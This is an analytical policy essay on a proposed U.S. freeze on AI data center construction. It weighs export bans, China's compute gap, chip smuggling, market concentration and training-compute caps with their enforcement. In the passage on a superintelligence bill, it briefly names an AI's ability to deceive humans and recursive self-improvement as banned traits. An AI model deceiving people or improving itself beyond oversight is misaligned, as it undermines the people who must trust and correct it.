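If the export ban worked, it would prevent leakage and also block chips that buyers had always planned to use abroad. In the first half of 2026, 78 percent of the world's new AI compute went to the United States, 何 reports, and 22 percent went to other countries. Some of that 22 percent came from China's own factories, but most of the rest depended on American designs or technology, so the ban would cover it. For every 10 gigawatts that the freeze stopped in the United States, the world could lose about 12. Leakage would be negative, and the bill would come close to stopping the growth of AI compute everywhere except China.

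### Whether China would catch up

Opponents warn that China would keep building data centers during a U.S. moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment says a halt would mean "ceding the field to authoritarian competitors". China has the electricity to keep building, since it generates nearly two and a half times as much as the United States, but it lacks chips.

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is among China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and which chips it holds from Huawei's sales. They concluded that it has the compute of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites that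 probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Horinger also uses about 2.6 times as much power per unit of compute as the Abilene site in Texas, based on the figure of about 170 megawatts for its active AI buildings in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. Colossus 2 would still have about eight times that much computing power if Congress froze it at its present size.

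Huawei cannot make enough chips to close that gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have the compute of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Huawei mainly lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to the processor. It has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. If it had to use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

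China had roughly 2 million H100s' worth of compute at the end of 2025, and the United States had about 14 million. If Huawei doubled its output every year, which is much faster than Epoch AI expects, China would reach the 2025 American total around the end of 2029. The United States has added a great deal of compute since 2025, so China would take longer to catch up if a freeze began in 2027. Other Chinese chipmakers would have to grow enormously to change this result.

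Recent Chinese projects are large but face the same shortage. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the developer Z.ai has finished a site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. At Horinger's efficiency, filling a gigawatt site would take more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but only to run models. That is about half of the 320,000 or so that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

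China's government has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centers in which 80 percent of the chips would be Chinese. James (2026) noted in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that limited chip production could delay the plan past its 2028 target.

The United States' lead in AI models is less secure than its lead in compute. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* estimates that the leading American developers are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals and have about seven times as much compute. If no construction moved abroad, a two-year freeze would delay American training by about twelve months, longer than that lead. On those figures, Chinese developers could catch up before the freeze ended.

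Chinese developers would find it much harder to pull ahead than to catch up. They can now copy methods that have already worked elsewhere, but once they reached the front they would have to make new discoveries. They would also have much less compute than their American rivals, who would keep all the capacity they had already installed. So opponents of a moratorium are right that a long freeze could cost the United States its lead in models, but it would be unlikely to give China a large lead.

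### Smuggled chips

China could gain much more from American chips than from its own. Less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output for 2026 would match everything Huawei makes this year. A construction freeze would leave Nvidia with millions of chips that its American customers could not install, so the company would badly want other buyers.

Chip smuggling is already substantial. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Other explanations are possible, but bookkeeping differences seem unlikely to explain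 such a large gap.

If the export ban failed, more chips would go to countries like Malaysia, and smugglers would have more to divert. An effective ban would leave these countries with far fewer chips, so any large shipment to a new campus there would be suspicious. But the Commerce Department would have to enforce the ban in nearly every country, and it already struggles to keep chips out of one. It would also have to judge how buyers planned to use their servers, because the same machine can process bank payments or train a model.

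Smuggling at its past scale would not be enough to undo the worldwide effect of a freeze. The chips that smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025 probably amounted to less than the Abilene site alone contains. Smuggling would matter much more to the balance of computing power between the United States and China, because China starts with so little.

### Stopping a race or starting another

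Supporters of the export ban can answer the warning about China by noting that the bill is meant to slow other countries too. The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The bill would use American control over chip technology to slow other countries without waiting for them to agree.

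A strict ban on exporting American data center technology would leave most of the world almost no way to compete in frontier AI, since no European, Gulf or Southeast Asian country can now build a frontier data center without that technology. The ban would be much less effective against China, which would go on making its own chips. Stopping that would take an agreement with the Chinese government, such as a treaty, and section 4 does not require the president to seek one.

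Critics reply that the ban would alienate the countries whose help the United States needs. Purser objects in Asterisk to "pushing a hodgepodge of American labor and environmental priorities on unwilling partners". Her point is fair, since a British safety regulator has no obvious reason to care whether Texas electricians have union contracts. Allies would also notice that the United States could keep using all of its existing AI compute, nearly three quarters of the world's total, while denying them new chips.

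Those allies also have leverage. The Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking machines, South Korea makes advanced memory, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. American controls on China work much better with their cooperation, and they might cooperate less if the United States treated them like China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues instead want a coalition of democracies that share data centers and supply chains. They suggest giving members preferential access to chips, which section 4 would prevent unless those members passed comparable laws.

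Purser also argues that long-lasting export controls encourage other countries to develop their own chips. In the short run, those countries would have few alternatives. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). China is already pursuing independence in chips, so the bill would not cause most of that effort.

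Her argument is much stronger over ten years. Governments in Europe, Japan and South Korea now have little reason to pay for chips made without American technology, because they can buy better ones from Nvidia. An embargo with no end date would give them a reason, and it would give Huawei many potential customers once the company had chips to spare.

Congress could avoid some of this by writing an easier test. It could exempt any country that freezes its own construction and requires safety reviews, regardless of its labor laws or electric bills. Britain or Canada could plausibly meet those terms, and their freezes would keep blocked American projects from moving there. The UAE probably would not agree, because it hopes to profit from the construction that the United States would turn away.

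## Whether a freeze would protect the companies that already have compute

A freeze would probably protect the companies that own data centers, shut out most newcomers and hurt the AI developers that rent. If demand for computing capacity keeps growing and supply does not, owners can charge more for their capacity or keep it for themselves. High profits normally attract new suppliers, who build until prices fall, but a freeze would make that construction illegal. Owners would therefore earn scarcity profits, meaning extra income for providing the same thing as before.

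### From 4 to 1 back to 50 to 1

Suppose an established company has 1 million AI chips and plans to have 2 million in two years. A challenger has 20,000 and plans to have 500,000. If both succeed, the established company's lead shrinks from 50 to 1 to 4 to 1. If Congress freezes construction today, the lead stays at 50 to 1. The established company ends up with half the chips it planned for, and the challenger with 4 percent.

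The challenger could try to rent the missing 480,000 chips. Tunguz (2026), an investor who blogs about technology companies, reported that the price of renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had risen from $2.75 an hour to $4.08 in two months. That increase would raise the cost of renting 480,000 of them for a year from about $11.6 billion to about $17.2 billion. The challenger would also have to find owners willing to rent out that many.

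Few challengers would get that far even without a freeze, because the missing chips and their buildings would cost around $30 billion at Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt. But xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, came close. It opened its first large data center in Memphis in 2024, and by the end of 2025 the company, now called SpaceXAI, was probably the fifth-largest user of compute among frontier developers. If Congress had frozen construction in mid-2023, xAI would have had to rent its chips, in many cases from competitors.

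### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Google alone owned about a quarter. The leading developers are a different group, and two of the largest own very little of the compute they use. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of compute use with the suppliers named in its *AI Chip Owners*.

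| Developer | Compute used at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceXAI |

These are middle estimates, and some are very rough. Google DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may well have had more than OpenAI.

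The industry was already becoming more concentrated even though anyone with enough money could build data centers. The five big owners' share of compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent less than two years later. Epoch AI calculated that if two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, together started with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80 percent within five years. A freeze would keep newcomers out, but it would also stop the largest companies from pulling further ahead by building. Its effect on competition should therefore be compared with a market that is already concentrating, not with the open, competitive market that some critics assume.

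### Anthropic as a tenant

Anthropic is already a large company, with $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but most of the compute it is counting on has yet to be built. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, concluded from the company's deals that its capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade. Epoch AI cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, less than a fifth of that total.

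Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026, prepared for its planned stock market listing, gives an idea of what a shortage of compute costs. The company has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion with Google's cloud business, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In the third quarter it also spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, more than a quarter of its operating expenses. The filing states that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals, and gives this spending as the main reason for the quarter's $567 million operating loss, which followed a $974 million operating profit the quarter before.

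Anthropic can lower its costs by replacing its short-term compute with cheaper capacity in data centers dedicated to its use, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A freeze would stop the unfinished ones. Depending on its contracts, Anthropic would probably not have to pay for compute its suppliers could not deliver, but it would have to keep buying at short-term prices or do without.

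Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, could make its position worse in a freeze. Under agreements from May 2026, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the two Colossus sites, and either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Further deals by October raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). At present, both companies can use the notice period to look for a better deal. In a freeze, Anthropic would have nowhere else to rent capacity, and SpaceX could demand a higher price. If the monthly price rose by 48 percent, as rents for Blackwell chips did, Anthropic would pay an extra $1.8 billion a quarter, more than three times its recent operating loss.

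SpaceX could also take the chips back for its own models. Anthropic's other main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it, and Forlini reports that Anthropic has warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business. As those cloud contracts expired, Google could move the chips to DeepMind, which would then keep growing during the freeze while its rivals shrank. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested heavily in Anthropic, so they have some reason to keep supplying it, whereas SpaceX seems to be interested only in the rent.

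That rent may be very profitable, but one estimate exaggerates the profit. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* suggests that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month, based on a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's figure for the typical cost, including computing hardware, is about sixteen times as high, so the lower figure almost certainly leaves out the chips.

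The effect of a freeze on Anthropic and OpenAI would depend heavily on its timing. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If a freeze began in early 2027, most of the capacity both companies plan would still be unbuilt. If it had to wait for a new president in January 2029, they might already have much of the capacity they want under long contracts. They would then be better protected from new rivals and less dependent on the short-term market.

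### Taxi medallions and hospital beds

New York City's taxi medallions are the best-known example of how much a cap can be worth. In 1937, when a medallion cost $10, the city stopped issuing new ones. It kept the number below 12,000 for about half a century and below 14,000 after that. By 2014, a medallion sold for around $1 million, which bought only the right to run a car as a taxi. At that price, the city's medallions were together worth more than $13 billion. Many drivers received none of this money because they leased their cabs from medallion owners by the shift. Others borrowed heavily to buy a medallion when prices were near their peak.

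Uber and Lyft then arrived with cars licensed in a separate category that the city had not capped. By 2018, medallions were selling for less than $200,000. Data center owners would face similar competition from outside the cap, because better algorithms would let developers do more with fewer chips and some companies would build overseas. The owners' profits from scarcity could be large at first and disappear within a few years.

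A less dramatic example is certificate-of-need laws, which require hospitals to get a state's approval before adding beds or expensive equipment. Congress began pushing states to adopt these laws in 1974 to hold down costs and stopped in the 1980s, but about 35 states still had them decades later. In 1998, the health economists Christopher Conover and Frank Sloan found that long-standing programs were associated with only about 2 percent fewer hospital beds, but with higher costs per admission and higher hospital profits. Acute care spending per person was about 5 percent lower, but total health spending was not significantly lower. The comparison cannot fully separate the effects of the laws from other differences between states, but it suggests that a cap can raise existing owners' profits even when it hardly reduces supply.

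A freeze on data centers would be much stricter than those laws, under which hospitals could still apply to expand and often succeeded. But AI chips don't last as long as hospital beds, and they normally lose value quickly as better ones appear. A shortage can offset that loss. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 for a year rose by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, even though the design was more than three years old and construction was booming. If no new American data centers were built, old chips would probably hold their value for much longer.

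### Universities, start-ups and open-weight developers

Universities might do better than expected, because a freeze would make data center space scarce rather than chips. Nvidia would lose its biggest American customers for new hardware and might have to cut its prices. A university with spare power in an existing machine room could then buy a few hundred chips cheaply, provided the room was too small to count as an AI data center. Researchers who rent from the cloud would be worse off. So would universities planning large shared clusters, because the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has no research exemption.

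The effect of a freeze on start-ups would depend largely on whether they train models or only use them. A company that sells legal software built on Claude needs no data center, but it would pay more if Anthropic raised its prices. A company training its own model would have to bid for chips against OpenAI and Google. Tunguz reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, raised its prices by 20 percent and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. Big customers can sign long contracts and pay in advance, but a start-up with eighteen months of cash cannot safely commit to three years.

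Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. A freeze would not take away the models already released, and adapting one takes far less compute than training a new one, which would help universities and start-ups keep up. But somebody still has to pay for the chips that run an open model. The companies that host these models all offer the same ones, so they compete mostly on price and have little profit to draw on if chip rents rise. Google, by contrast, can run its own models on its own chips and wait for prices to fall.

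A freeze would also make it harder for new American groups to train frontier open models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which already publish some of the best open models, could keep building at home with the chips they could get. American universities and start-ups might rely even more on Chinese models.

### Why the likely winners are against it

Supporters of a freeze can point out that the big technology companies' trade group opposes it, which would be strange if a freeze helped those companies so much. Anthropic doesn't appear to welcome hostility to data centers either. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that the company's prospectus was expected to list public anger about AI and data centers as a key risk. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes named compute and energy as the company's biggest hurdles.

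The opposition is good evidence that these companies expect to make less money under a freeze than they would by growing, but it is poor evidence that a freeze would leave competition unharmed. In the example, the established company loses a million chips it wanted but ends up 50 times as large as its challenger instead of 4 times. It could oppose the freeze sincerely and still end up in a safer position. The companies also have different interests. Nvidia would lose sales whatever happened to competition, Anthropic would lose capacity, and a cloud owner with few plans to build might do well.

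Companies that already have compute could change their views on a freeze once it was in force. Taxi owners fought for years to keep competing cars off New York's streets, and hospitals have often defended certificate-of-need laws that also restrict their own expansion. A company that had paid for compute at scarcity prices, or borrowed against it, would have a lot to lose when construction resumed. It might lobby to finish its own half-built campuses and to keep the freeze in place for everyone else.

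### Ways to limit the advantage

Congress could cap the price of renting chips. This would help existing customers such as Anthropic, especially if the law also stopped owners from canceling contracts to charge more. It would do little for newcomers, because more companies would want chips at the capped price than could get them, and the owners would choose who did. Google could respond by renting out fewer chips and using more itself. New York regulated taxi fares throughout the long rise in medallion prices, and medallion owners still collected the profits from scarcity.

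An access quota would help newcomers more directly. The United States had compute equal to about 14 million H100s at the end of 2025. If owners had to reserve 1 percent of that for universities and small companies, the reserve would equal 140,000 H100s, seven times what the challenger in the example starts with. Since 2024 the National Science Foundation has run a pilot program, the National AI Research Resource, through which agencies and companies provide researchers with computing time. A compulsory version would need officials to choose among thousands of applicants and to spot start-ups that were fronts for large companies. Owners would also demand compensation for the chips they gave up, and would have a stronger case if the government paid them less than the market price.

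A tax on the extra profits created by a freeze would take some of the owners' gains but leave them their chips. If the freeze raised the value of every H100's worth of American compute by one dollar an hour, owners would gain about $120 billion a year at full use, once old contracts had expired. The freeze would already forbid owners to build, which weakens the objection that windfall taxes often discourage production, a common complaint about the federal oil tax of the 1980s. A tax on rental income would miss the chips Google uses for its own models, because Google doesn't pay itself rent, and would encourage it to keep more of them for its own use. Congress could avoid this by charging for every large cluster of chips in operation, at a rate that followed the market price. The money could pay for university computing, or for the sharing of AI's gains that Sanders wants, though new competitors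 would still be unable to build data centers.

Exempting small sites would help universities and most start-ups. A clear 20-megawatt threshold, without the bill's vague test of use "at scale", would let a newcomer install roughly 14,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is plenty for them but far less than a frontier developer needs. Congress would have to limit the exemption to companies with no large sites, because otherwise Amazon could build hundreds of small ones.

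A short, fixed term would probably do the most to help serious challengers. Investors might wait two years for a company to build its data center, but few would wait for Congress to settle AI safety, jobs and the climate. Companies that already own data centers would also have less time to profit from the shortage and less reason to lobby to protect those profits. The law would need to let customers leave contracts signed during the freeze, because a three-year minimum agreed in its second year would keep them paying shortage prices long after the freeze ended. A shorter freeze would slow AI less, however. On the estimates for a complete halt with no leakage, cutting the freeze from two years to one would reduce the delay to frontier training from about twelve months to five.

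## Freezing construction compared with limiting training directly

A two-year construction freeze would delay frontier training by about a year if no construction moved abroad, and it would hold up some banks and universities along with AI developers. Purser, in Asterisk, calls the moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it would regulate buildings to limit compute, and limit compute to slow AI. Congress could instead regulate training directly, but that would be harder to enforce because outsiders can rarely see what a company's chips are training, whereas data center construction is easy to spot.

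### Counting the calculations

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the number of calculations used to train one model. The government would set a threshold, require developers to report large training runs in advance, and forbid any run that would exceed the threshold. The total for a run is:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, since they spend much of their time waiting for data.

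Suppose a developer has 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak, and training typically achieves a quarter of that. The cluster then does 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 = 5 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, or about 4.3 × 10²³ a day. In 100 days it would do 4.3 × 10²⁵. If the law capped a training run at 10²⁵ calculations, the developer would have to finish the run in about 23 days.

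| Cluster | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 23 days | 231 days |
| A 20-megawatt site with 14,000 newer Nvidia chips | 13 days | 132 days |
| OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 11 hours | 4.5 days |

The middle row assumes chips two and a half times as fast as an H100. A site of that size would be just small enough to fall outside the power test in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, but it could exceed 10²⁵ operations in two weeks. At the recent rental price of $4.08 per chip per hour, that run would cost about $18 million. The size of a building is therefore a poor guide to how large a model a developer can train in it.

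An inspector could check the total against the model's design. Training takes roughly six calculations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only the ones used count. A model with 480 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 480 billion × 15 trillion calculations, or 4.3 × 10²⁵, which matches 100 days on the 20,000 chips. If the developer had declared a model a tenth of that size, training it on the same text would take only 10 days, and the inspector could ask how the chips were used for the other 90.

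The law could also limit the speed of a cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) mentions 10²⁰ calculations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed, as a figure that regulatory proposals often use. An older U.S. Senate bill used the same number to define a "covered data center." Hardware is easier to check than a training run, but a slower cluster can reach the same total number of calculations by running for longer. A cluster just under the limit would reach 10²⁶ calculations in about 46 days.

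The amount of computation used to train a model is only an indirect measure of how dangerous the model is. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, defend using it, arguing that tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody has thought to test for. A regulator can also work out how much computation a training run will use before it starts.

### Laws that set duties above a threshold

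The European Union and California already use compute thresholds, but neither forbids training above them. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers that train models above it must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

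A threshold that only triggers paperwork can be fairly crude without doing much damage. If it covers a harmless model, the developer only has to file the forms. A cap that covered the same model would make it illegal, so a cap needs a better-chosen number or a way to grant exceptions.

Under a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, developers of advanced AI would have to take part in a federal testing program before deploying a system, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they deployed it without complying. Developers could still train the system and use the results to plan the next one.

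### A draft treaty with very low limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be allowed but monitored. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product or improves an existing one.

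Those limits are far below current practice. Training SpaceXAI's Grok 4 took about 500 times as many calculations as the draft would allow. Developers could keep running existing models but could not build better ones by the usual methods.

The draft would also require owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. The threshold is far below the size of a gigawatt campus because it limits what undeclared hardware could do. At a quarter of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take almost eight years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so anyone trying to break the ban would have to wait years or link many hidden clusters together.

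MIRI's draft would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms would otherwise make its limits on training useless. This is the draft's most intrusive provision. Governments have little experience stopping progress in mathematics and software, and researchers can develop new ideas without a building or a permit.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more calculations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting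 development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

The permanent ban covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' first description was broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

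The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that shows any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and this ban could matter more in practice. The characteristics include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release describes current models as able to hack into computers and automate research. If that description is accurate, the leading developers would be breaking the law by keeping the models they already have.

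The libertarian magazine has a good case, but a court might read the bill more narrowly. A press release doesn't determine what a law means, and a model that runs some experiments by itself has not automated the whole research process. Still, reckless violations as well as deliberate ones could bring up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would want to rely on the narrower reading. The sponsors could fix most of this problem by defining the six traits with specific tests. As introduced, the bill could do far more immediate damage to AI companies than a construction freeze, which would leave every existing model running.

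In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. The skinny bill would still need to define the term, which the longer bill uses once without defining.

### What people inside the companies have asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, a cap, or a halt to construction, which probably made it easier for people with quite different views on a pause to sign. If the tools existed, governments could decide later how strictly to use them.

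Dario Amodei of Anthropic had been moving in a similar direction. In June he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). By September he had concluded that better safeguards were not enough and that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

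Amodei (2026) followed in November with a proposal for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which had five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government pacing of the most advanced work. Officials could block training that looked too risky. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

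Amodei still opposes a general pause. He thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits, and he believes careful companies can build AI safely. A construction freeze would fit poorly with these views because it would slow companies regardless of how careful they are. It would also affect his own company, which rents most of its compute and is waiting for much more.

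The waiting period would matter more as AI development sped up. If a developer now takes six months to go from one generation of models to the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half. If using AI in research cut those six months to two, the same wait would at least double the cycle. A construction freeze would matter less, because each year of it delays training by less when algorithms improve faster. Some evidence suggests that this speedup has begun. Reason cites an estimate by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was being used in research.

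These are upper limits on the effect, because a developer could use the wait to prepare data, experiment with older models and plan the next training run. The law would also have to define "much stronger", or a company could release five slightly stronger models in a row and never have to wait.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more to Amodei as the plan's author than to the plan itself. He agrees that competition pushes companies to take risks, but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially at the suggestion of the company that was winning the race. That objection was reasonable against the September essay, whose first step was voluntary, but it is weaker against legislation that officials would enforce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter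 laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking lenient rules for itself would normally ask for the opposite.

### Hitting the right target

A training cap targets AI training much more precisely than a construction freeze does. It would not affect a bank's payment system, a video service or a hospital's servers, however many megawatts they used. It would also leave companies free to build data centers to serve customers with existing models. Because it would allow all this electricity use and construction, it would not suit people who want to protect a river or keep electric bills down.

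A cap on training compute could still affect more than a few of the largest companies. Hardly any models had passed 10²⁵ floating-point operations when the EU chose that threshold, but Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by the middle of 2025, and a well-funded start-up can now afford a training run of that size. A pause at 10²⁵ would stop some models that are well behind the frontier. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt most start-ups, but it would also permit many more models with worrying abilities.

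Neither a cap nor a freeze distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size. A very large weather model might need more calculations than a smaller model that is good at designing viruses. Amodei's plan and the superintelligence bill are both meant to address this problem by focusing on what a system can do, but capability tests are less precise than a count of calculations, and some can only happen after the developer has trained the model.

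In Asterisk, Purser suggests building up the government's ability to make such judgments. She would fund a safety institute with the authority to assess risks and require evaluations of frontier models, and would protect whistleblowers. These measures would take time to set up, but they would be useful with or without a halt, and they would help officials learn about the models already running, which a freeze by itself would not do.

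### What inspectors could see

A construction freeze is much easier to enforce than a limit on training. Cranes, cooling towers and new power lines are visible from the air, so a developer could not build a gigawatt campus in secret. Swapping old chips for faster ones inside an existing building could be hidden, so a freeze that also banned upgrades would need some inspections.

An inspector can tell from a site's electricity use that its chips are busy, but not what they are calculating. With access to the network, the inspector could often distinguish training from serving customers, because chips training one model usually exchange data in a steady pattern, while the activity of chips serving customers rises and falls with demand. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model spends much of its time writing trial answers, the same work it does for customers, before learning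 from them.

The government could check compliance with a training limit inside the United States by demanding purchase records, computer logs and sworn statements, and by punishing people who lied. A frontier run involves many engineers, any of whom could report a violation. Several employees of AI companies publicly supported the superintelligence bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), so a company planning an illegal run could hardly count on all its engineers to stay silent.

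Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax. The tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax from wages before anyone can avoid it, and auditors check the accounts afterward. For compute, the equivalent of withholding would be controls on the hardware. Under offline licensing, for example, a chip would stop working after a set amount of use unless its owner got a new license. Under a "fixed set" design, a chip could exchange data quickly only with an approved group of other chips, limiting the size of a cluster. A registry would track each chip from the factory to its owner, and sellers would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

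Inspectors could also test a developer's account of a training run. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit described a method in which chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model as it trains. The developer hands over a record of the run, and inspectors repeat small parts of it to check whether one snapshot leads to the next. This would make a false record hard to produce, but inspectors would need access to the chips and a safe way to handle the developer's most valuable secrets.

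Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of the mechanisms they propose are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes, and millions of chips without such controls are already in use. A cap on training within one country could begin with records, audits and whistleblowers. A treaty between countries that distrust each other would need the stronger tools, because American officials can't subpoena a Chinese laboratory.

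### Better algorithms and later training

A fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve, because developers can get a better model from the same number of calculations. The table shows how long it would take before a training run at the cap could match Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. These times use the same slow and fast estimates of algorithmic progress as the range of delays from a freeze.

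| Cap | Algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year | Algorithms improve 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.5 years | 8 months |
| 10²⁵ | 6 years | 18 months |
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's draft) | 10 years | 2.4 years |

These times are rough and would be longer if the cap also slowed research. Even so, a low cap would probably hold training back longer than a two-year construction freeze could. A cap of 10²⁵ would immediately forbid another training run the size of Grok 4's, even on chips a developer already had.

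Regulators could lower the cap as training becomes more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it whenever a new model matches the abilities of earlier ones using less compute. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a new act of Parliament. In the United States, Congress would have to delegate that power clearly or pass a new law for each change.

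To offset two years of progress at the slow rate, regulators would have to lower a cap of 10²⁵ to about 2.8 × 10²⁴. At the fast rate, they would have to lower it to about 6 × 10²², which a university with 100 H100s could reach in four weeks. A cap written for a handful of large companies could then apply to thousands of laboratories, and inspectors would have far more places to visit. MIRI's limits on research are an attempt to avoid this.

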